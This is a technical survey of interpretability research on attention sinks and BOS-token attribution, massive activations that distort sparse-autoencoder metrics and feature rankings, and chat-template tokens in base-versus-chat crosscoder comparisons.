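Arora and colleagues excluded the BOS token from ADAG's attribution profiles because it received most of the input attribution in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They suspect attention sinks cause this, since neurons in those layers depend on attention for information from elsewhere in the text.

A high score on BOS reveals almost nothing about the content of the prompt. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) notes that a fixed first token's internal states do not depend on the text after it, because the first position can't attend to that text. A head therefore copies the same vector from BOS for every prompt, and only the attention weight on it changes. The BOS score resembles the constant term in a regression, except that it varies with how much attention the heads place on BOS.

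ADAG ignores how tokens influence where attention is directed, so the words that determine a head's attention weight on BOS get no credit for it. Suppose a name in the prompt lowers that weight from 0.9 to 0.5. The name gets credit for what the head copies from it, but not for the drop in the contribution from BOS. Two prompts can therefore have different BOS scores because of words whose own scores don't reflect that influence.

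The score for BOS also depends on the baseline. ADAG's scores add up to the model's entire output score rather than to the change from a realistic alternative text, so BOS gets credit for effects that are present whatever the user writes. An attribution method can avoid this by keeping BOS in the baseline. In integrated gradients, $x_i - x'_i$ is then zero for BOS, so its score is zero. Completeness still holds, and the other tokens' scores add up to the difference those tokens make when BOS is already there. Shapley values give the same guarantee if BOS is present in every altered text. Both methods can also credit a word for drawing attention away from BOS if they let the attention weights change.

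This reading of BOS depends on the causal mask, which stops a position from attending to later ones. In *BOS Summary*, Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) removed the mask for BOS in one layer while the model processed the prompt, so BOS could collect information from the whole input. This weakened the sink and moved more attention to the prompt's content. Average accuracy on four image-and-text benchmarks rose by 1.2 to 1.7 points over the same style of prompting without the change. In a model altered this way, a BOS score would partly reflect the prompt, so discarding it would lose information.

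### When the text has no BOS token

In models without a BOS token, the first token of the text often becomes the sink. Shi and colleagues gave one such model, Qwen3-4B, inputs from several tasks and found that, after layer 7, the vector at the first position had nearly the same size and direction across inputs. If a text for such a model starts with un | h | appiness, "un" may receive a large score because of its position, and a reader could take this as evidence that the model relied heavily on the negation.

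Discarding the first token's score is riskier when the token belongs to a real word than when it is BOS, because part of the score may reflect the token's content. Before the massive activations appear, heads can still read the token's identity from the first position, and later tokens may need that information to assemble the word. Afterwards, normalization suppresses most of what distinguishes one first token from another. Attention to "un" in the earliest layers may therefore reflect its content, whereas attention to it in the middle layers mostly copies a near-constant vector. Calculating separate scores for the early and middle layers would help distinguish these two cases.

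The inflation is probably much smaller in Mistral, where only 3% of heads had an attention sink at the first position without BOS. In chat prompts, the first position usually holds a template token rather than a word.

### Dropping the sink and rescaling

Attention displays often leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to add up to one. Suppose a head gives BOS a weight of 0.90 and three words weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. Leaving out BOS and dividing the other weights by their sum, 0.10, gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. This makes the differences between the words easy to see, when they were almost invisible on a colour scale that runs up to 0.90.

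The cost is that the display no longer shows that the head was nearly idle. A second head, which pays nine times as much attention to the words, gives exactly the same picture:

| Head | BOS | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Words after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly idle | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |
| Active | 0.10 | 0.54 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 |

The loss causes an error when a tool averages over heads. Suppose the active head has the opposite preference, with 0.09 on the first word, 0.27 on the second and 0.54 on the third. Rescaling each head before averaging gives the words 0.35, 0.30 and 0.35, as if the two heads mattered equally. Averaging the original weights and then rescaling gives 0.15, 0.30 and 0.55, which reflects how little the idle head attended to the words, so a tool that has to rescale should do so after averaging.

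Dropping BOS from a complete attribution breaks completeness, because the remaining scores add up to the total minus the BOS score. Rescaling them to a fixed sum can distort them badly if some are negative. For example, if BOS scores 7 and three words score 2, 1 and −2.9, the word scores add up to 0.1, and dividing by that sum turns them into 20, 10 and −29. Leaving the word scores unscaled and reporting the BOS score separately beside the display is safer, and lets the reader see the word scores clearly and check how much of the total they account for.

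Shares calculated without BOS, such as those that Arora and colleagues reported for the eight preceding tokens, can also be misread as shares of the total attribution. If BOS holds 60% of a neuron's attribution and those eight tokens hold half of the rest, their share of the total is only 20%.

### Weighting attention by what the head copies

Another approach keeps the sink but corrects for how much the head copies from it. A head's output is a sum of terms $a_{ij}\,x_j W$, so the size of position $j$'s contribution is

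$$a_{ij}\,\lVert x_j W \rVert.$$

The vector $x_j W$ is the value vector of position $j$ multiplied by the head's output matrix. Suppose its length is 0.05 for BOS and 1 for each of the three words. The nearly idle head then has contributions of 0.045, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. BOS receives 90% of the attention but makes up only 31% of the summed contributions, and the first word now has the largest score. The contributions are also small in absolute terms, so the display still shows that this head did little.

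The correction helps only if the value vector at BOS is short, which can vary between heads. If it is long, BOS keeps a high score even though its contribution is the same for every prompt. Length also ignores direction, so vectors from two words can partly cancel and still both score high, and a long vector may have no effect on the output under study.

ADAG accounts for direction, since its gradients follow the copied content through to the neuron. BOS still received most of the attribution in later layers, which suggests that what heads copy from the sink isn't always negligible, or that many small contributions add up. Weighting by value vectors therefore improves on raw attention, but it doesn't replace a baseline that includes BOS.

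### Designs that change the problem

Some newer models give attention an explicit place to go. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models use a learned sink, an extra score $b$ that each head includes in its softmax:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{b} + \sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}.$$

No token corresponds to $b$, so the weights on the tokens can add up to less than one. If the learned sink took all 0.90 in the example, the three words would keep their weights of 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01. A display would then show that the head was nearly idle without colouring any token misleadingly.

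The learned sink doesn't always fully replace the first token. Lai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MiniMax Sparse Attention*, added one to a pilot model with 10 billion parameters. It absorbed most of the surplus attention in some heads, but in others the first token remained the main sink. Since it also brought no consistent improvement in perplexity, they left it out of their final design. This was a single pilot model, so GPT-OSS may behave differently, but a learned sink doesn't justify trusting first-token scores without checking them.

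That final design uses sparse attention, in which each position attends only to selected blocks of earlier text. The model picks 16 blocks of 128 tokens, always including the one that contains the current position. Lai and colleagues found that the model learned to select the block at the start of the text with high probability across all layers and heads, although the design doesn't require it. In the two layers they show in detail, every sampled head gave a substantial share of its attention to the first token.

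Gates are more effective at removing sinks. A gate multiplies a head's output by a number between zero and one that depends on the current input, so the head can add nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to. When Sun and colleagues added a gate to each head, the share of heads with a sink fell from 46.0% to 6.4%, with no change in perplexity. Gates that did not depend on the input left the share at around 41%.

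But attention weights in a gated model can mislead in a new way, because they don't include the gate. If a head puts weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on three words and its gate value is 0.1, it contributes only 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 of their content. A map of the weights alone would overstate the head's contribution, as rescaling does, so the display should multiply the weights by the gate.

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further to use as few connections between tokens as possible. Their method can switch off individual connections after the softmax, so the remaining weights need not add up to one. Attention to the first position stayed high through the later layers of the original GPT-2, but was close to zero from layer 5 onwards in the sparse version, with only slightly higher prediction loss. But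 an attribution for the sparse model doesn't necessarily explain the original, because only 40–50% of the most important heads were the same in both.

Other models, called hybrids, combine ordinary attention with layers that use linear attention, which needs less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* found that the token with the largest activation changes more often from one layer to the next in these models. The first token is still the most common sink, but sinks can also fall on punctuation or on words such as "the" and "of". A tool that removes only the first position may therefore leave some sinks in the display.

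### Whether sinks are waste or useful

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, argue that heads with strong sinks are largely redundant. When they removed heads one at a time from three models, removing those with the most attention on BOS barely changed accuracy on a broad knowledge test. They then removed many such heads together. At a pruning ratio of 25%, Gemma-3-12B's average accuracy on a set of multiple-choice tests fell only from 71.6% to 69.4%, while two other ways of choosing what to remove brought it below 58%. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell further, from 67.3% to 63.1%, and its perplexity rose from 7.7 to 20.6, so at least some of the removed heads were useful to the model.

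Removing the sink itself can do far more damage. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on models that keep only a sliding window of recent text in memory. Once the first few tokens dropped out of the window, perplexity rose by orders of magnitude, and keeping just four of them in memory reversed the increase. Sok and colleagues acknowledge that models trained with BOS get substantially worse without it.

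These results are compatible because they concern different interventions. Removing a mostly idle head has little effect, but removing the position where idle heads put their attention forces them to put it on other tokens. Sun and colleagues therefore interpret sinks as a substitute for gates, which would explain why sinks almost disappear when the model has real gates. They also found that sinks help heads concentrate on nearby text, and that sinks became rare when training left out predictions from short contexts.

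Shi and colleagues think sinks are useful but too strong. They weakened the sink in Qwen3-4B by masking some of the entries that normalization amplifies most. Without further training, this raised accuracy from 53.8% to 54.3% on one benchmark and from 86.7% to 87.5% on another. These gains are small but consistent with their view.

Another proposal is that the model uses sinks to store information for later use. A fixed BOS token can't hold information about the prompt, because the first position can't attend to the tokens after it. Sinks further along could, such as a period that can attend to the whole sentence before it. A high score on a period may therefore be worth examining, even in a display that rightly leaves out BOS.

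## Massive activations in sparse autoencoders

Sun and colleagues showed that early feed-forward networks write massive activations into the residual stream. These activations also interfere with SAEs. The training loss squares the reconstruction errors, so a few positions with enormous values can dominate both what an SAE learns and how accurate it appears. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) studied this problem in ten language models. They trained SAEs on vectors from a middle layer of each model, using Wikipedia text and at most 64 active features per position. They usually repeated the training five times with different random starting values to see which features recurred.

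### One direction with most of the variance

The first principal component of a set of vectors is the direction along which they vary most. In the middle layers of the ten models, this direction accounted for 70% to 99.9% of the total variance, although the vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions.

A few extreme positions are enough to cause this. Suppose one token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the rest have 0. The variance along that direction is $0.01 \times 0.99 \times 1{,}000^2 = 9{,}900$. If the variance in all other directions adds up to 100, the first accounts for 99% of the total. In Delisle and Tan's data, tokens with unusually long vectors made up only 1.4% of the positions in GPT-2 and 1.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

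The models depend on this direction, but in some of them it contains little information beyond a token's position. Replacing each token's value along it with the overall average raised Llama-3.1-8B's loss (its average prediction error) from 2.60 to 4.61. Using the average for tokens at the same position instead left the loss at 2.60. The results for GPT-2 were similar. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the position average still raised the loss from 2.58 to 4.44, so the direction must also contain information that differs between tokens at the same position.

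### How the usual score hides errors

The standard quality score for an SAE is the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\sum \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\sum \lVert x - \mu \rVert^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average vector and the sums run over all positions. "Variance explained" is one minus this fraction.

Let $w$ be the dominant direction's share of the variance. Each error $x - \hat{x}$ has a part along the dominant direction and a part at right angles to it, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squared lengths of the two parts add up. The variance divides in the same way, into a fraction $w$ along the direction and $1 - w$ outside it. Dividing the summed errors by the total variance therefore gives

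$$\mathrm{FVU} = w\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\parallel} + (1-w)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp},$$

where $\mathrm{FVU}_{\parallel}$ is the unexplained fraction along the dominant direction and $\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp}$ is the unexplained fraction of everything else. SAEs reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, and it accounted for less than 0.3% of the total error in Delisle and Tan's SAEs. Dropping the first term leaves

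$$\frac{\mathrm{FVU}_{\perp}}{\mathrm{FVU}} \approx \frac{1}{1-w}.$$

The measured ratios matched this formula to within 0.2%.

In Qwen-2.5-7B, $w$ is 0.99888 and the FVU is 0.00037, so the SAE explains 99.96% of the variance. But only 0.00112 of the variance lies outside the dominant direction, and $0.00037 / 0.00112$ is about 0.33. The SAE therefore fails to explain about 33% of the remaining variance, roughly 890 times the overall FVU. An SAE that perfectly reproduced only the dominant direction would still explain 99.89% of the variance.

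| Model | Dominant direction's share | Variance explained | Unexplained outside the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.56% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.17% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 99.14% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 95.33% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.33% | 21.7% |

Of the nine models compared, Qwen-2.5-7B has the best reported score but also the largest error outside the dominant direction. The score is therefore unsuitable for comparing SAEs across models or layers unless $w$ is similar.

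These shares come from texts that Delisle and Tan cut off at 128 tokens. The first position makes up a smaller part of a longer text, so its extreme values contribute less to the variance. In Pythia-160M, the dominant direction's share fell from 88% with 128-token passages to 67% with 512 tokens and 33% with 2,049. The score would probably hide less error on long documents, at least in models whose massive activations occur mainly at the start.

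### Important features that don't recur

Researchers often rank features by importance and study only the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan measured a feature's importance by setting it to zero in the SAE's reconstruction, passing the result to the language model, and recording how much the loss rose. They counted a feature as shared with another training run if that run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the feature.

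In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 expected for a random choice of 50. Qwen-2.5-7B and three Pythia models gave similar results, with 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 unmatched. Yet these features seem to matter a lot, since removing just one from a GPT-2 SAE can raise perplexity by 17%.

Earlier work had shown that SAE features vary between runs. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a large SAE for Llama 3 8B recurred across runs. But *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that stable features carry most of the information needed for reconstruction and prediction, while unstable ones have little effect individually. That seems to contradict the GPT-2 result.

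Both findings can be true because the problem is concentrated at the very top of the ranking. Across all features, Delisle and Tan also found a weak positive correlation between importance and reproducibility, between 0.11 and 0.19. In GPT-2, 5.5% of the top 50 features recur, compared with 60.1% of the top 300 and 46.6% of the whole dictionary. Someone who reads only the top 50 heatmaps would therefore see mostly features that don't recur, a problem that a study of average features would miss.

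### Many ways to build the same direction

The unstable features arise because an SAE can rebuild the dominant direction in many equally good ways. Suppose a vector has length 100 along that direction, $v$. One feature pointing along $v$ could reconstruct it with an activation of 100. So could two features at 60 degrees to $v$, on opposite sides:

$$d_{+} = 0.5\,v + 0.87\,u, \qquad d_{-} = 0.5\,v - 0.87\,u,$$

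where $u$ is at right angles to $v$. With an activation of 100 each, the parts along $u$ cancel and the sum is $100\,v$. Another training run could use a different perpendicular direction, $u'$. If $u$ and $u'$ are at right angles to each other, the features from the two runs have a similarity of only 0.25 in absolute value, well below the 0.7 needed for a match.

The SAEs in these experiments were mostly TopK SAEs (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*), which keep only a fixed number of the largest activations. TopK limits how many features are active but not how large their activations are, so the loss doesn't favour the single feature over the pair. Delisle and Tan proved that infinitely many TopK SAEs can reconstruct an isolated direction perfectly. The proof leaves out everything else a real SAE has to reconstruct, so it shows that the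 instability is possible but not how common it is.

The measured features fit this explanation. Features almost at right angles to the dominant direction recurred at the normal rate, and the few that pointed nearly along it recurred in every run. Features in between, which Delisle and Tan call tiles, recurred at most 2.6% of the time. Each model had between 38 and 106 tiles, about 1% of the features in use.

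The same geometry explains why tiles look so important. Removing $d_{+}$ from the example leaves $100\,d_{-} = 50\,v - 87\,u$. The vector loses half of its dominant value and gains a large component along $u$ that the original lacked. In four of the models, removing only the perpendicular parts of the top 50 features reproduced 88–100% of the damage. Most of the apparent importance therefore came from disrupting the cancellation between these perpendicular parts, not from losing the dominant direction.

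The size of the problem also depends on how importance is measured. When Delisle and Tan replaced a feature's nonzero activations with nonzero values it takes elsewhere, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, but only 27.5% of Pythia-1.4B's did. Setting features to zero therefore exaggerates the problem in some models but doesn't create it in all of them.

Heatmaps are a poor way to look for a common meaning among the tokens that activate a tile, because they mostly highlight places where the model has written a massive activation. In GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen-2.5-7B, about 63 of the 64 features active at positions with unusually long vectors were at least partly aligned with the dominant direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the tiles fired almost exclusively on the BOS token.

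### Exceptions

The two Gemma-2 models did not have this problem. Their dominant directions had the smallest shares of variance (78% and 70%), and most of their top 50 features recurred (87% and 92%). The problem also disappeared in the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, where the dominant direction had only 11% of the variance and 96% of the top features recurred.

The type of SAE also matters. An L1 penalty increases with the sum of the SAE's activations. In the example, this sum is 100 for the single feature and 200 for the pair, so the penalty favours the single feature. In SAEs with this penalty and no fixed limit on active features, 95–100% of the top 50 recurred in every model tested. Paulo and Belrose had also found that such SAEs were more stable than TopK ones.

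Adding the penalty to a TopK SAE for GPT-2 raised the share of the top 50 that recurred from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction error changed by less than 1%. The number of partly aligned features rose from about 65 to 1,307 per run, and 72% of them recurred, whereas the simple example would predict a single aligned feature. The penalty seems to make different runs learn similar combinations rather than eliminate combinations.

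### Leaving out extreme positions

The simplest remedy is to ignore the first position. In Llama-3.1-8B, this reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%, and in GPT-2 from 97% to 4%. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the share stays at 99.7%, and in Pythia-1.4B it only falls from 96% to 92%, because these models also have massive activations at later positions. Even in Llama, the remedy depends on the BOS token, and without one, ignoring the first position only lowers the share from 98% to 91%.

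Where it works, this remedy can also fix the importance ranking without retraining. When Delisle and Tan ranked the features of their existing GPT-2 SAEs but ignored predictions at the first position, the share of the top 50 features that recurred rose from 5.5% to 70%.

Filtering by vector length removes extreme activations at any position. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on data that excluded vectors more than ten times the median length. On ordinary tokens, the GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Gemma-2-2B versions were slightly more accurate than the standard SAEs, but the Qwen-2.5-7B version left 34% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained, compared with 28% for the standard SAE.

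The filtered SAEs reconstructed the extreme tokens very poorly because they had not been trained on them. For GPT-2, the squared error over all tokens was 3.5 times the total variance, so predicting the average vector for every token would have been more accurate. Replacing GPT-2's vectors with these reconstructions gave a loss of 5.32, compared with 4.11 for the standard SAE. A filtered SAE is therefore usable only if the analyst also keeps the original vectors for the extreme tokens.

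### Removing the direction

Another option is to exclude features aligned with the dominant direction from the ranking, without changing the SAE. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine similarity with that direction was at least 0.01, which removed between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features. The more thorough method, which they call bypass, subtracts each vector's component along the direction before training. The SAE reconstructs the remainder, and the original component is then added back, which preserves the signal that the language model's attention sinks depend on.

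The table gives the percentage of features that recur in another run:

| Model | Whole dictionary | Top 50 | Top 50 after exclusion | Top 50 with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46.6 | 5.5 | 77.5 | 73.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 62.9 | 6.0 | 90.0 | 92.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 47.8 | 6.0 | 95.0 | 99.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.2 | 39.5 | 90.5 | 94.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 58.1 | 87.0 | 96.0 | 93.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 58.1 | 92.0 | 92.0 | 94.5 |

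Exclusion works about as well as bypass for finding reproducible features, and it needs no retraining. In most models, neither method makes the dictionary as a whole much more stable. With bypass, 44% to 68% of all features recur, about the same as without it.

Bypass improves reconstruction, but the gain is large only in Qwen-2.5-7B. In that model, the error outside the dominant direction fell by 33.9%, and the damage from replacing the model's vectors with the SAE's reconstructions fell by 44%. In the other models, the error fell by only 0.8–4.9%. Bypass stores one extra number per position, but this doesn't explain most of the improvement. When the SAEs used 63 features instead of 64 to compensate, they kept 68–80% of the gain in three models and 99% in Qwen.

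### Effects on labels, probes and steering

Reproducible features aren't necessarily easier to interpret, so interpretability has to be tested separately. Delisle and Tan had one language model label the 100 most important features and another use the labels to predict where the features fire. With Qwen2.5-32B as the labeller, bypass raised the average AUROC from 0.47 to 0.73 for GPT-2, from 0.55 to 0.73 for Pythia-1.4B and from 0.52 to 0.72 for Qwen-2.5-7B. Before bypass, the labels therefore predicted firing at about chance level.

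However, the score fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 0.80 to 0.76 for Gemma-2-2B. Llama's score may have fallen because features that fire only on BOS are very easy to predict. If so, its higher score before bypass reflected easy features rather than informative ones.

Bypass changed the average accuracy of probes trained on 20 features by less than one percentage point in every model, across sentiment, news topic and emotion classification. This is unsurprising because the probes used the features most informative about each task, and the dominant direction has little information about the tasks. Classifying with that direction alone gave 38–40% accuracy, compared with 79–86% for the full vectors.

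In a steering test, the researchers tried to switch a model's preference between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five features from a sentence with a different subject. They chose the five from each method's top 50 features and counted a switch as a success only if changing an irrelevant noun had no such effect.

| Model | Standard ranking | After exclusion | With bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
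| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

The standard ranking yielded no usable features in the first three models. Both methods therefore improved on it, but most attempts still failed. In Pythia-160M, every method scored zero. On a second task, identifying who receives an object, only GPT-2 improved substantially, from 0.4% to 12.3% after exclusion.

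### Which published SAEs are affected

Many researchers use published collections of SAEs instead of training their own. Delisle and Tan checked several by dividing the error outside the dominant direction by the total error. A ratio near 1 means the reported score is barely misleading.

| Collection | Median ratio |
|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | 1.05 |
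| Gemma Scope 2 (Gemma-3-1B) | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B), all tokens | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope (Qwen3-8B), without extreme tokens | 1.03 |

The choice of training tokens explains much of the difference. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) leaves out the tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, which removes most of the problem in Llama-3.1-8B. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a similar exclusion, but it works less well in the middle of Gemma-2-9B, where the ratio is still about 1.56.

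OpenAI's SAEs use every position but rescale each vector to the same length, as Gao and colleagues describe, so a massive activation can't make one vector count for more than another. For the same GPT-2 SAE, the ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled vectors but 10.9 when Delisle and Tan measure the error on the original ones. A low ratio on the rescaled vectors doesn't mean the SAE reconstructs the original vectors equally well in all directions.

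McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also rescaled their vectors in *Gemma Scope 2*, but by one fixed number per layer. This changes the error and the variance by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. They also left special tokens out of their evaluation, but a ratio of 2.1 implies that one direction still accounts for about half of the variance in the remaining tokens. Delisle and Tan tested only the SAEs for the 1-billion-parameter model, so the ratio may differ for larger models.

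In *Qwen-Scope*, the Qwen Team (2026) filtered out extremely long vectors during training but didn't state the cutoff. The paper reports that in two models, including the one Delisle and Tan tested, these vectors occur mostly at the first token. Removing about 0.8% of tokens brought the ratio close to 1 in the early and middle layers. When all tokens were included, the layer 7 SAEs did worse than predicting the average vector everywhere. A heatmap made with these SAEs should therefore leave positions with extremely long vectors blank, since feature activations there come from vectors unlike those in the training data.

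## Chat-template tokens

A chat model's input includes BOS and template tokens that mark turns and speakers, none of which the user wrote. Like BOS, the template tokens can attract high scores for reasons unrelated to their content. But the vectors at some template positions also contain information about the user's request, which the BOS vector can't.

### What the user sees and what the model receives

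According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide to a widely used software library, a language model continues a single sequence of tokens, whether or not it has been trained for chat. It has no separate channel for roles or turns, so the software writes them into the sequence. If a user asks "Where is Paris?" and the model answers "Paris is in France," the user sees only these two sentences, but the sequence also contains tokens that mark the roles and turns.

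The table lists what the chat version of Gemma 2 receives before it starts to answer, in the format that Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes:

| Part of the input | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the text | BOS | 1 |
| Opening of the user's turn | start-of-turn marker, "user", newline | 3 |
| The question | "Where", "is", "Paris", "?" | 4 |
| End of the user's turn | end-of-turn marker, newline | 2 |
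| Opening of the model's turn | start-of-turn marker, "model", newline | 3 |

The user wrote four of these 13 tokens, and the template added the other nine. A 500-token request would have the same nine template tokens, but they would make up less than 2% of the input. Each further exchange adds ten template tokens, because the template also closes the model's previous turn.

Chat templates differ between models and change over time. Google designed earlier Gemma chat models for only two roles, the user and the model. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* describes new turn markers and an added system role for general instructions. A tool that finds template tokens with a list written for Gemma 2 would miss Gemma 4's new turn markers.

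Formatting mistakes can also add tokens. Hugging Face warns that some tokenizers add a BOS token to text that already has one from the template, which can hurt the model's performance. A display that hides only the first position would still show the second BOS.

### Why information collects after the request

The four template tokens before the question can't contain any information about it, because no position can attend to later text. At the start of a conversation, their vectors are the same whatever the user asks. A high score on one of them therefore gives no more information about the request than a high score on BOS.

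The five template tokens after the question are useful places to collect information, partly because they are the same in every conversation. Chat training can therefore teach the model to perform the same computation there, whatever word the request ends with.

They also come after the whole request. The end-of-turn marker is the first sign that the request is complete, because the user could still have added another sentence after the question mark. Similarly, the model can first represent the whole of a split word at the word's last token.

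Finally, these tokens come immediately before the answer. The model computes the answer's first token from the vector at the final newline, so anything that influences that token has to reach this position. Later answer tokens can attend to all five positions and could use information collected there instead of gathering it from the request again.

### Features that chat training adds

These properties explain why a model might use template positions, but not whether it does. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, compared the base version of Gemma 2 2B, which has had no chat training, with its chat version. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that reads both models' vectors at the same position and rewrites them with one shared dictionary:

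$$\hat h^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat h^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$ for both models but a separate direction in each, and $b^{\text{base}}$ and $b^{\text{chat}}$ are constant vectors. If a feature is of no use for reconstructing the base model's vectors, $d_j^{\text{base}}$ should shrink towards zero. Minder and colleagues compared the lengths of the two directions with

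$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert)}\right).$$

The score is 0.5 when the base and chat directions are equally long, and 0.95 when the base direction is one tenth as long as the chat direction. A feature counted as "chat-only" if its score was at least 0.9.

The number of chat-only features a crosscoder finds depends heavily on how it is trained. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty found 3,176 among 73,728 features, but about two thirds of them also helped explain the base model's vectors. The penalty grows with the lengths of a feature's base and chat directions, so it can push the base direction to zero even when the concept exists in the base model. It also lets the crosscoder split one shared concept into a base feature and a chat feature without increasing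 the penalty. A crosscoder that instead limits the number of active features found only 134 chat-only features, and just one of them also helped explain the base model's vectors.

Of these 134 features, 40% fire mainly on template tokens, and 67% have at least a third of their activations on template tokens. These are large shares given that each conversation contains only a handful of such tokens, especially since half of the training text came from the web rather than from chats.

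The 40% figure describes the features that this crosscoder found, not everything that chat training adds. A shared feature reduces reconstruction error in both models, so the crosscoder favours shared features over chat-only ones. For example, a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error more than a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models* (Dumas, Minder and Nanda, 2025) argues that a chat-only feature must therefore be unusually important to enter the dictionary, which favours features that fire often. Template tokens occur in every conversation, so this bias could inflate their share.

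*Open Source Replication of Anthropic’s Crosscoder paper for model-diffing* describes an earlier crosscoder for the same two models. It replaced Gemma's template with the plain labels "User:" and "Assistant:" because the official template often broke the base model, though the post questions whether this choice was principled. Minder and colleagues counted 265 chat-only features among that crosscoder's 16,384, or 1.6%, compared with 4.3% in their own L1 version. They suggest that the earlier crosscoder's missing template and smaller dictionary may partly explain the difference.

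### Swapping vectors at template positions

A feature can fire at a position without affecting the answer, so Minder and colleagues also ran a causal test. They took 512 conversations with answers written by the chat model and ran both models on them up to layer 13, the middle of the network. They then built a hybrid that used the chat model's vector at every template position and the base model's vector everywhere else:

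$$h^{\text{template}}_i = \begin{cases} h^{\text{chat}}_i & \text{if token } i \text{ is a template token,}\\ h^{\text{base}}_i & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The researchers ran these vectors through the chat model's remaining layers and compared the resulting next-token probabilities with those of the unaltered chat model. They measured the difference with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different.

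| Positions with the chat model's vectors | Full response | First nine tokens |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.482 | 1.69 |
| Template positions only | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| All positions (the unaltered chat model) | 0 | 0 |

The swap closes about 50% of the gap over the full response and 70% over the second to tenth tokens. Minder and colleagues left out the first token because the model computes it at a template position, where the hybrid already has the chat model's own vector. Its divergence would almost always be close to zero, so including it would make the swap look better than it is.

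For comparison, Dumas and colleagues ranked the 3,176 most chat-specific features of the better crosscoder and transferred the top half of them at all positions. Swapping the template positions alone did as well or slightly better. The comparison favours the swap in one respect, because the swap copies whole vectors, including everything the crosscoder fails to capture. That missing part is substantial. They report that transferring only the crosscoder's reconstruction error closes 60% of the gap, as much as transferring its entire reconstruction of the difference between the models.

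The remaining half of the gap shows that chat behaviour doesn't depend on template positions alone. The hybrid still uses the base model's vectors for the request and for the part of the answer already written. As the answer gets longer, these positions make up more of what the model attends to, which may be why the swap works better near the beginning.

This result could also mean either that the chat model stores information about the request at template positions, or that the base model's vectors there are poor because its training data contained few examples of the template. The earlier finding that the template often breaks the base model makes the second explanation plausible. Swapping in template vectors from an unrelated conversation would be a useful control. If the divergence stayed low, the template positions would mostly supply a general signal to behave like an assistant. If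 it rose, they would also supply information about the particular request.

### What a highlight on a turn marker means

Individual features give better evidence that these positions contain information about the request. Minder and colleagues wrote pairs of similar prompts to check what each feature responds to. The numbers beside the prompts are the feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt:

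| What the feature responds to | Activations on template tokens | Prompt with a high activation | Prompt with a low activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for detail | 93% | A "detailed" apple cake recipe: 82.2 | A "one sentence" recipe: 0 |
| Requests for a summary | 50% | "Summarize the following text": 100.6 | "Critique the following text": 16.7 |
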